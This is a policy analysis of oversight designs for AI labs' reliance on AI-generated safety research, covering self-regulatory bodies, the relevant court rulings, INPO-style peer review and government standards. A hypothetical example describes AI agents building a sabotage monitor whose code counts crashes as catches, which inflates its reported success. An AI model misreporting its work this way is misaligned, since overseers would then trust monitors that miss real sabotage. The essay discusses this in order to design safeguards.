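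An SRO offered them a procedure they could help design. On 25 June Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and links to Thomas's April article. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, pushed officials to work faster on clear rules for the industry.

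*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed Hassabis's idea, and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

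The administration drafted an executive order to create an SRO for frontier developers and circulated it internally. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) reported that the effort had stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned their Standards Authority without federal oversight. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

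The order could have done only part of the job anyway. Thomas thinks Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust suits, and federal agencies could buy only from labs that followed the resulting standards. Congress has put agencies other than the SEC in charge of SROs for the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn overstates the SEC's position by saying that no other federal agency has a clear legal mandate to hand powers to SROs and supervise them. The SEC's authority concerns securities, so it would probably need a new law to supervise the testing of AI models.

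### How the proposals differ

The Treasury-backed plan is the hardest to assess because it is less detailed than the others. The new body would report to the SEC, and the plan would give Wall Street as well as Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards. When Bloomberg described it in July, the funding, the kinds of tests and the SEC's exact role were all unclear.

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis |
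|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Anyone with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations; the supervisor updates the threshold | Developers of frontier models; 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of capability | Labs whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks |
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three; members elect the industry governors | A mix of independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
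| Supervisor | A new agency built from part of CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government; no agency named |
| Funding | A levy on companies that sell computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Enforcement | Examinations and lighter sanctions by the SRO; suspensions and large fines by the supervisor | Annual outside audits; labs attest before release that they followed their own frameworks | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, a test that models must pass |
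| Foreign and open-weight models | Foreign labs must comply but get no vote; companies may deploy only open-weight models that the supervisor has cleared | Agreements with other governments to accept each other's approvals | Can cover any frontier model, whatever its origin and whether it is open or closed |

The threshold determines which companies have to pay for compliance and which can vote on the rules. Thomas gives the supervisor control of the threshold because existing members could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Hassabis leaves the benchmarks to the standards body, while Google would let either that body or the government's standards institute write the capability test. A company that fears a cartel of the leading labs, as Cohere's Aidan Gomez does, has good reason to prefer Thomas's version.

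Thomas changed his mind about how much control to give the labs. In April he suggested turning the Forum into the SRO, giving every member firm a board seat and charging the labs fees. By July he preferred elected industry seats and a levy on computing power, so that no single lab would have much influence through its vote or its money. The levy would not fully separate the body from the labs, because Google is both a lab and a large seller of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues for a stricter separation, in which AI companies could fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining "safe" or "tested".

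Google's plan would start with the weakest enforcement. Until the FARO has substantive standards, auditors would check only whether a lab had followed its own safety framework. The lab could respond to problems before the auditors finalised their report, which would go to the FARO confidentially. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's own announcement, describes the audits as voluntary. At this stage, each lab would set its own acceptance criterion for AI-generated safety work. If a lab's framework allowed it to rely on its model's research without replicating it, an auditor could confirm only that the lab had followed the framework.

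Thomas would have examiners audit much more of a lab's work, from data selection and training to monitoring after release. Models that a lab uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests. This requirement would cover many research agents, since a lab can use a model for its own research before selling it. But a model that passes can still produce bad research, and Thomas does not propose a test for the research itself.

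The proposals also cover different dangers. Google wants benchmarks for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hassabis adds tests for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, and wants models to produce reasoning that people can read. Much AI-generated safety work concerns deception, so his proposal would be easier to extend to that work.

### A replication rule from request to appeal

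None of these proposals includes a rule about AI-generated evidence. As an illustration using the procedures in Thomas's July design, a rule could require a separate team to replicate such evidence before a lab uses it to decide on a release.

Suppose the supervising agency finds that several labs have released models based on AI-written research that nobody had replicated. It asks the SRO to propose a rule within 90 days. If the SRO sends nothing, or sends a proposal that doesn't address the problem, the agency can write the rule itself. The labs would rather draft the rule than leave it to officials, so they have a reason to meet the deadline.

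The SRO's technical staff prepare a draft with help from researchers on loan from the labs. They first have to define AI-generated evidence. Anthropic's measure of when Claude "led" a project is partly subjective, so they might instead count any result for which AI agents wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments. They also have to define replication. If the original method closed 85% of the safety gap, they might require the replicating team to close at least 75% on new tests.

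"Separate" is the hardest word to define. Suppose that 10 out of 100 results are flawed and that all the sound ones replicate. A second team that writes its own code and chooses its own tests might expose five of the flawed results, leaving five among the 95 that pass. A team that reuses the original code might expose only one, leaving nine among 99, and so do a lot of work for very little extra assurance.

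The SRO publishes the draft for comment. A start-up objects that it has too few researchers to form a second team, so the SRO allows it to hire an outside one. An academic points out that a lab could try five teams and report only the one that succeeded. The SRO had missed this, so it revises the draft to require labs to report every attempt.

The rule then goes to the agency, which can approve it or send it back. Thomas thinks the agency may also need the power to edit rules, but he would require it to give reasons, keep to the SRO's subject matter and accept court review. In this case the agency approves the rule. If the SRO later wants to change the 75% requirement, it could use the fast track from Thomas's April article, under which minor changes take effect immediately and the agency can suspend them afterwards.

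A year later, a lab releases a model after its AI agents have built a tool to monitor the model for sabotage. The agents reported that the tool caught 190 of 200 planted attempts, and a second team got the same result. The SRO's examiners read the records and find that the model crashed before it could act in 160 of the trials, and that the agents' code counted each crash as a catch. In the 40 trials that ran properly, the tool caught 30 attempts, or 75% instead of the reported 95%. The second team had used the same AI model to write its code, which contained the same mistake.

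The lab argues that the rule requires a separate team and that it used one. Thomas's process would begin with an attempt to settle. The lab might agree to repeat the trials with another company's model and accept closer monitoring in the meantime. It might also have to explain why its safety officer, whom the SRO had licensed, signed off on the evidence. If the lab refuses to settle, the case goes to formal adjudication, and the lab can then appeal to the SRO's board, the agency and a federal court.

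The judges would have to decide whether "separate" applies to the software a team uses as well as to its members. Courts can answer that sort of question without judging whether the monitor is good enough. But the model is already on the market, and an appeal could last longer than its commercial life. If the agency suspends the model during the appeal, the lab may lose months of sales over evidence that turns out to be sound. If it does not, the public bears the risk that the monitor misses real sabotage. Congress would need to decide, before the first dispute, whether a model can stay on the market during an appeal.

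### Whether a private body may hold these powers

The Constitution limits the power Congress can give a private organisation over a company that has not consented. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such an organisation may use government power only if it works under an agency with real authority over it. Courts have found this requirement easier to apply to writing rules than to enforcing them.

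The clearest rulings come from horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised it but could check only whether its rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it could not question the Authority's policy. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement in 2022.

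Congress then gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, using language from the law on the SEC and FINRA. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) notes that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rule-making system have accepted it. An SRO could therefore write the replication rule with fairly little legal risk, provided its supervisor could change the rule.

Enforcement is much less secure. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers, because the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) held that the FTC's power to review a penalty afterwards was insufficient. In Judge Duncan's analogy, if a city lets private car enthusiasts stop drivers and issue speeding tickets, the enthusiasts are still enforcing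 the law even if the police may review the fines later.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could control enforcement by changing the enforcement rules, and so had "the final say" (quoted in the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*). Three states that lost that case asked the Supreme Court to hear it (Thornton 2026, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*). As of July, the Fifth Circuit had put its own ruling on hold, and the law firm Jones Walker thought Supreme Court review was likely.

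FINRA has so far survived legal challenge, with one restriction. In 2022 it fined the broker Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. It later tried to expel Alpine through an expedited proceeding, and Alpine sued. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could fully review the decision (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes the ruling as narrow, and the majority did not decide Alpine's broader challenge to how FINRA appoints its officials. One judge would have gone further because the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or initial decisions (Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*).

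The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, after the Justice Department called it an "especially poor vehicle" for the constitutional question (Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025)). In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of the remaining claims because Alpine and an affiliated firm had not pleaded them adequately. She held that their claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). FINRA still operates much as before, but no court in these cases has upheld its whole structure as constitutional.

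The designers of an AI self-regulator could learn from these cases by giving its supervisor more control over enforcement. The Fifth Circuit distinguished the FTC from the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. Thomas's proposal would let the supervisor enforce rules directly and punish the SRO for neglecting its duties, but only the board could remove its own members, to protect them from political pressure. The supervisor would therefore lack one of the powers the court relied on when it distinguished FINRA, and a company challenging a suspension would raise that in court.

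Requiring the agency to approve searches, charges and penalties in advance would meet the Fifth Circuit's objection more directly. This would be a heavy burden in horse racing, where the Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by early June 2026. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, so an agency could realistically review each serious step before it happened. The agency would still need staff who understood the evidence, and CAISI's position in 2026 was not encouraging, since its director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

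Some critics think no amount of supervision would be enough. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and that FINRA's enforcers are not. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in a case against the SEC. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horse-racing Authority because it was a private corporation and the requirement applies to government bodies. An AI SRO could lose this defence if officials gained lasting control over who sits on its board. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent directors. This would make the SRO look a little more governmental, although later boards would choose their own members.

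### The drift towards government control

An article from the Cato Institute accepts much of the case for self-regulation but argues that these legal protections would gradually destroy its advantages. Without government supervision, an SRO is a private body exercising public power with too little accountability, but close supervision requires the same approvals, hearings and appeals that slow down an agency.

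Securities regulation moved toward closer government supervision for decades. In the 1930s Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress soon extended the arrangement to brokers outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. After self-regulation had left gaps, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, requiring federal approval or review for more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC also used informal pressure. Cato calls the process "federalization" and grants that some of it was justified.

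For AI, the harm would depend on who controls the supervising agency. Thomas notes that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he relies on the SRO's board to keep politics out of the SRO's decisions. If the agency gradually takes over those decisions, the board would offer little protection. A lab could then face political intervention like the one Anthropic faced in June, but through an organisation that the industry funds.

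Cato would split the work among several smaller private bodies. A body for cyber attacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for testing. The private bodies could design tests and carry out audits, while a federal agency would either decide when to impose sanctions or block releases, or promptly review those decisions before they took effect. Giving the private bodies less power to coerce would reduce the constitutional risk. Cato acknowledges that Congress would have to stop labs from choosing the most lenient body.

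AI-generated safety work fits this plan badly. A training method that makes models less deceptive is relevant to cyber attacks, biological weapons and almost everything else a model might do, so no specialist body would clearly be responsible for checking it. CAISI could include a replication requirement in its minimum standard, but then a government agency would be writing the acceptance criterion.

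## The case for peer review among operators, as in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has reviewed American nuclear plants for more than four decades without the legal backing that a supervised SRO needs. Membership is voluntary, but every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has joined. Members lend INPO staff to inspect one another's plants, and each accepts a confidential grade. AI labs could have AI-generated safety work checked in a similar way, by people who do the same work elsewhere, but the nuclear operators started with several advantages that the labs lack.

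### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

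After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment, and told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and have plants independently evaluated against them. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that safety practices before the accident had been appalling and that INPO became a powerful force for changing them. The title refers to the utilities' motive, which was that even one with a perfect record could lose its business because of another utility's operators.

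The blogger Jack Devanney thinks the motive was more directly financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, all reactor owners help pay when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant owner's insurance, so in effect they insure each other. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small compared with the cost of a plant. Fear of what the public and Congress would do after a second meltdown was probably a stronger reason to act.

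### How an evaluation works

INPO begins with written standards, called performance objectives and criteria, which it drafts with its members and which cover 15 areas of a plant's work. They describe excellent performance, often well beyond what the law requires. The fullest public description of the process is INPO's chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, published in May 2026.

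A team visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews involve 18 to 25 people, and much smaller teams make the visits in between. The reviewers study the plant's data beforehand, then watch the staff at work on site, including how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. When they find a serious gap, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement", and INPO later checks whether the plant has fixed it.

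INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025. They know what a well-run plant looks like because they work in one, and they take ideas back to it. Other industry employees join INPO on loan for 18 to 24 months.

At the end of a visit, the team briefs the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a score from 1, the best, to 5. The team often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet shown up in the data. Members may not pass the report to outsiders or use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage. INPO's president has traditionally shown the chief executives one another's ratings at a closed session of their annual conference, so anyone with a poor score must face peers whose companies he is putting at risk. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May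 Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that there was "no question" that chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

Poor ratings also cost money. Most utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and that NEIL uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member, which would put its insurance at risk.

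None of this is cheap. INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, including people on loan. That is about $5 million for each of its 22 members, though the budget also covers a lot of training and some work abroad. The Frontier Model Forum's $3 million is $500,000 for each of its six members.

### The regulator behind the peers

The NRC sets the legal minimum, and it can fine an operator, order a reactor to shut down or revoke a licence. When INPO finds a problem that the law requires a utility to report, it tells the utility to do so. If the utility has broken federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

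This division of labour matters for AI-generated safety work because an acceptance criterion is a minimum. INPO sets standards for plants to aim for, and a plant with a mediocre score keeps running as long as it satisfies the NRC. Labs that copied only INPO would get good advice about checking AI-written research, but somebody else would still have to decide when the research was too weak to use.

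The NRC relies on INPO in turn. It accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as a way for utilities to meet a federal rule. Panels of five decide on accreditation, and three of the five members come from outside the utilities, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan to inspect plants less often. This reasoning could become circular. If utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC stands behind it, weakening the NRC could eventually weaken INPO.

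### The safety record

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal. By the end of 2024, the median plant could produce more than 93% of its maximum output. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, going from 60% to 90% adds about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $100 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer. In 1980 a typical US reactor shut down automatically several times a year, and most now go a year without an automatic shutdown. These shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO traced the increase to equipment such as turbine generators and transformers. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes a federal commission's finding that the industry had also cut collective radiation accident rates to a sixth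 of their 1980s level.

No US power reactor has melted down since 1979. That period covers about 4,500 reactor-years, enough to say with 95% confidence that the average meltdown rate was below about one per 1,500 reactor-years. Six AI labs would need 750 years to accumulate as many lab-years. A peer reviewer for AI would therefore have to learn from smaller failures, as INPO does when it counts shutdowns.

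INPO's contribution to the improvement is much harder to determine because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That fits the industry's account, but the results of such a model depend on what its builders assume would have happened without INPO.

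At the same time, the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had received since 1954. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds evidence that this loss made plants safer. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes any safety culture the industry had to the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults in individual plants.

Economics mattered too. From the late 1990s, companies selling power in competitive markets bought almost half of the country's reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the accompanying mergers were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. INPO membership cannot explain that difference, since the reactors that stayed with regulated utilities also belonged to INPO.

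INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit, especially for spreading lessons between plants, which nobody did properly before 1979. But it worked alongside a tougher regulator and owners who earned more when their reactors kept running. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

INPO's current figures are hard to judge from outside because it keeps its findings on individual plants private. It aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for the precursors of more serious ones, by 2030. INPO called this goal challenging in a chapter it wrote for the NRC in January 2025. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year. These statements could both be true. Place also said that just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention,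 so INPO is at least willing to tell the other 30% or so that they have work to do.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO already knew that the plant had serious problems and had criticised its owner, Philadelphia Electric, in confidential evaluations for years, but the company had not done enough in response.

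INPO's peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant and knew what INPO thought of the people in charge. For years before that, INPO's warnings had stayed private and had little effect while the plant kept earning money. During the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing assessment of its senior management. Trout, relying on Rees, writes that INPO brought down the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

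INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors both missed years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. INPO does not publish its ratings, so there is no official public record of how it had scored the plant.

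Many people in the industry had assumed that boric acid on such a hot surface would dry out and do little harm. Reviewers from other plants probably believed this too, because they had trained in the same places. INPO responded in 2003 with a programme of visits aimed at this kind of corrosion, and in 2004 it issued principles for a strong safety culture. But peers notice more easily when a plant falls short of accepted practice than when accepted practice is wrong. AI labs would have the same problem if, for example, they all relied on a model's written reasoning to reveal cheating and that reasoning stopped being reliable.

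### What happened when the oil industry tried it

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The presidential commission that investigated it took evidence from INPO's leaders and considered whether offshore oil companies could follow INPO's model. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* argues that effective government oversight was necessary but not sufficient to reduce the industry's risks enough. The commission recommended a safety body run by the industry but separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's technical standards and lobbies on the industry's behalf.

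API responded by creating the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011 as one of its own units. API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, according to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023). API had spent much of the previous two decades resisting federal attempts to make safety management systems compulsory.

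Ten years after its founding, the centre had 18 members, including 11 of the about 60 operators working in US federal waters. Cost had kept many smaller firms away, according to Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*, so the centre dropped its dues for API members and cut them to $5,000 for others. The National Academies' 2016 report *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* suggested making the centre independent and membership compulsory. The centre's director replied, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, that he would love everybody to join but that non-members could already use its tools.

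The centre has had some influence. After the spill, the federal regulator required operators to have safety management systems and to get them audited. The first audits used such different methods that the regulator could not tell how well many of the systems worked. The centre wrote common instructions and began accrediting auditors, and in 2013 the regulator gave it a formal role. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API had more influence over safety after the crisis than before it.

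The labs' planned Standards Authority looks more like this centre than like INPO. It would certify auditors but not send one lab's researchers to inspect another lab, and a few companies would control it at the start. The oil industry shows that a body like this can make audits more consistent while leaving most of the industry outside it.

### Would it work for AI labs?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, makes the most explicit comparison between INPO and AI. He argues that one lab's carelessness could wreck the whole industry's reputation, so the labs need some way to police each other. He sees the beginnings of an AI version of INPO in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks it has "a very long way to go". He proposes that governments require insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual owned by the labs. The mutual would become the centre of self-regulation, as NEIL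 and INPO are together for nuclear power.

Other researchers have mostly borrowed from the government's role in nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals to make developers demonstrate that risks are below set limits, to copy nuclear liability law and to require reports of accidents and near misses. Thomas responds to the nuclear model by pointing out that the industry created INPO only after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island, and that nobody supervises INPO. He prefers a supervised SRO. None of these sources discusses peer review of AI-generated safety work, so applying their arguments to it is an inference.

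Trout's case depends on a failure at one lab hurting the others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, whoever owned them. An AI disaster on that scale could bring similar restrictions on every lab. But after a smaller failure, customers might switch to a rival, which people buying electricity in 1979 could not do. So a lab could gain from most of its competitors' mistakes and be hurt only by the worst ones.

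Sharing the consequences of an accident doesn't always persuade companies to join. An accident at any of the nine start-ups in a federal programme to get new kinds of reactor running quickly would hurt the others, but Camacho found only one of the nine in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Oklo, which Sam Altman backs, hopes to join. Another said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. These firms have less to lose than a utility with a working plant, and they are closer in culture to AI labs than the utilities of 1979 were.

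Competition makes peer review harder to start. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies, so a visitor from another plant was not a rival. Some utilities now compete and still share what they learn through INPO, which suggests that peer review can survive competition once it is established. But they all sell the same electricity, and good maintenance practices are not very secret. By contrast, an OpenAI researcher reading transcripts of Claude's experiments would learn which ideas Anthropic was pursuing. Gallier reports that INPO is already negotiating confidentiality agreements with reactor developers who want to protect their designs. Outside reviewers such as METR would pose less of a threat, but few outsiders are qualified.

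A nuclear operator also makes money by avoiding the failures that INPO looks for. An AI lab benefits from catching a bad training method before wasting months on it, but if an AI-written monitor misses sabotage, the lab may never notice, and the model will sell just as well in the meantime.

INPO's infrequent visits suit an industry that runs similar reactors for decades. A lab could replace its research agents several times between two visits. INPO's continuous monitoring, introduced in 2014, would be a better model. INPO sends US plants an updated summary of their performance twice a quarter and steps in when the data show a decline. It has also adapted to some new technology, including a gas-cooled reactor in China. But AI lacks the long record of ordinary failures that INPO's analysts use to judge which changes in the data matter.

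Insurance would be difficult to copy. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together provide policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that cyber insurers took decades to make their customers safer. Trout partly agrees, noting that Three Mile Island's owner already had commercial liability insurance. He thinks a mutual does better because its members pay for each other's accidents. With six equal members, each lab would bear a sixth of any other lab's insured loss, which would give it a strong reason to inspect the others. But six companies are too few to spread the cost of a catastrophe, and they might all need to claim at once if they relied on the same flawed method.

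The Peach Bottom case suggests that the lack of a regulator would be a more serious problem. The US government can act against a lab, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's inspectors, who visit plants regularly and could act on a peer reviewer's warning. A lab could fail to act on a bad review for years, as Philadelphia Electric did.

Secrecy would do more harm in AI for the same reason. INPO says, plausibly, that plant staff speak frankly because its reports stay private, but the public can still read the NRC's own inspection reports. If the labs copied INPO's confidentiality without an NRC, the public would have to take the industry's word that its AI-generated safety work was good enough. Companies that share a reputation also have a reason to hide problems together. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging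 facts about both companies began to come out. Trout writes that the two companies settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more publicity.

### What visiting reviewers might inspect

The following visit is hypothetical, and no lab or consortium has proposed it. Suppose six labs agree to review how each decides whether to rely on AI-generated safety work. They write a few objectives, such as "whoever accepts a result can explain why it is sound". A team of 20 spends two weeks at one lab. Twelve are researchers from the other labs, and the other eight are academics and permanent staff of the review body.

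Before the reviewers arrive, the lab sends them figures on how much safety research its agents did and how much of it people checked. The reviewers, not the lab, pick 30 results that the lab has relied on in the past six months and 10 that it rejected. For each one, they ask the person who made the decision what they read, what they reran and what would have changed their mind. They include rejected results to see whether the lab throws away sound work.

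They also sit in on ordinary review meetings. They would learn more from watching someone approve 15 experiments in half an hour than from reading the lab's written policy. One reviewer reads the raw logs behind an AI-written monitor, looking for mistakes like the one in the earlier example, where the agents counted crashes as catches.

The team could run a fairly close equivalent of INPO's simulated emergencies by slipping 20 flawed pieces of research into the lab's normal queue, with the chief executive's consent but without telling the people who do the checking. If the checkers caught eight, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. That would be enough to reject a lab's claim that it catches 80% of errors, but not to distinguish a mediocre process from a terrible one. With 100 flawed pieces and 40 catches, the interval would narrow to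 between 30% and 50%. Preparing that many convincing fakes would take a lot of work, and the team would have to remove every one afterwards so that nobody built on it.

On the last day, the team leader tells the chief executive that the lab gets a 4. The lab's staff check benchmark results well but accept AI-written monitoring tools after reading only a summary. The lab has a month to change this, because it would be using different models if the next visit were two years later. The heads of the other five labs see the score at their next meeting.

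If the lab still releases a model that depends on one of those monitors, the reviewers cannot stop it. At a nuclear plant, INPO could make sure the NRC knew of any broken rule. The AI reviewers could go to the lab's board, or to any external auditor the lab had hired under the Joint Commitment, if the confidentiality agreement allowed it.

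## The case for standards set outside the industry

In that hypothetical visit, the reviewers could give the lab a 4, but nobody had set a minimum that its AI-written monitors had to meet. Many people want someone outside the industry to set one. Some would give the job to a government agency that can enforce its rules, and others to an independent private board whose members do not work for the labs. As before, applying their proposals to AI-generated safety work takes some inference.

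### Why a government might set a different minimum

The main argument for government standards is that people outside the labs would bear so much of the loss from flawed safety work. In the earlier example, a lab put *L* at 20 and *D* at 5, and an agreement with its rivals lowered the acceptable chance of a flaw from 20% to about 5%. Suppose the public would also lose 480 from flawed work, bringing the full *L* to 500. An agency that counted everyone's losses would accept only about a 1% chance of a flaw. But it would also have to count what customers lose when a useful model arrives late. If that raised *D* to 50, the limit would rise to about 9%. A public standard could therefore be laxer than the labs' shared one, though it would at least count the public's losses.

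In September 2026, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. They complained, among other things, that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Labs can also use unreleased models for safety research, and outsiders would have just as much trouble learning the results.

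Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His reason is that one company can put the public at risk by defecting, even if all the others behave safely.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Every model above a threshold of computing power would be tested for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either an agency or private bodies it inspected could do the testing, and the government could block or reverse a release. Until 2026, Amodei had favoured a lighter approach. In 2023 and 2024, he thought nobody knew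 enough about the risks to write good rules, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

Aviation offers good examples of acceptance criteria set by a government. US rules require an airliner's structure to bear, for at least three seconds, one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, no matter who designed it. A similar rule for AI might require a monitor to catch 95% of planted sabotage in a held-out test, whether a person or an AI wrote the monitor's code.

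The FAA also shows how much a government regulator can end up depending on industry. It lets manufacturers' employees make many of the findings needed to certify an aircraft. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency with too few experts would be tempted to let the labs check themselves in the same way.

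### Who has to prove what

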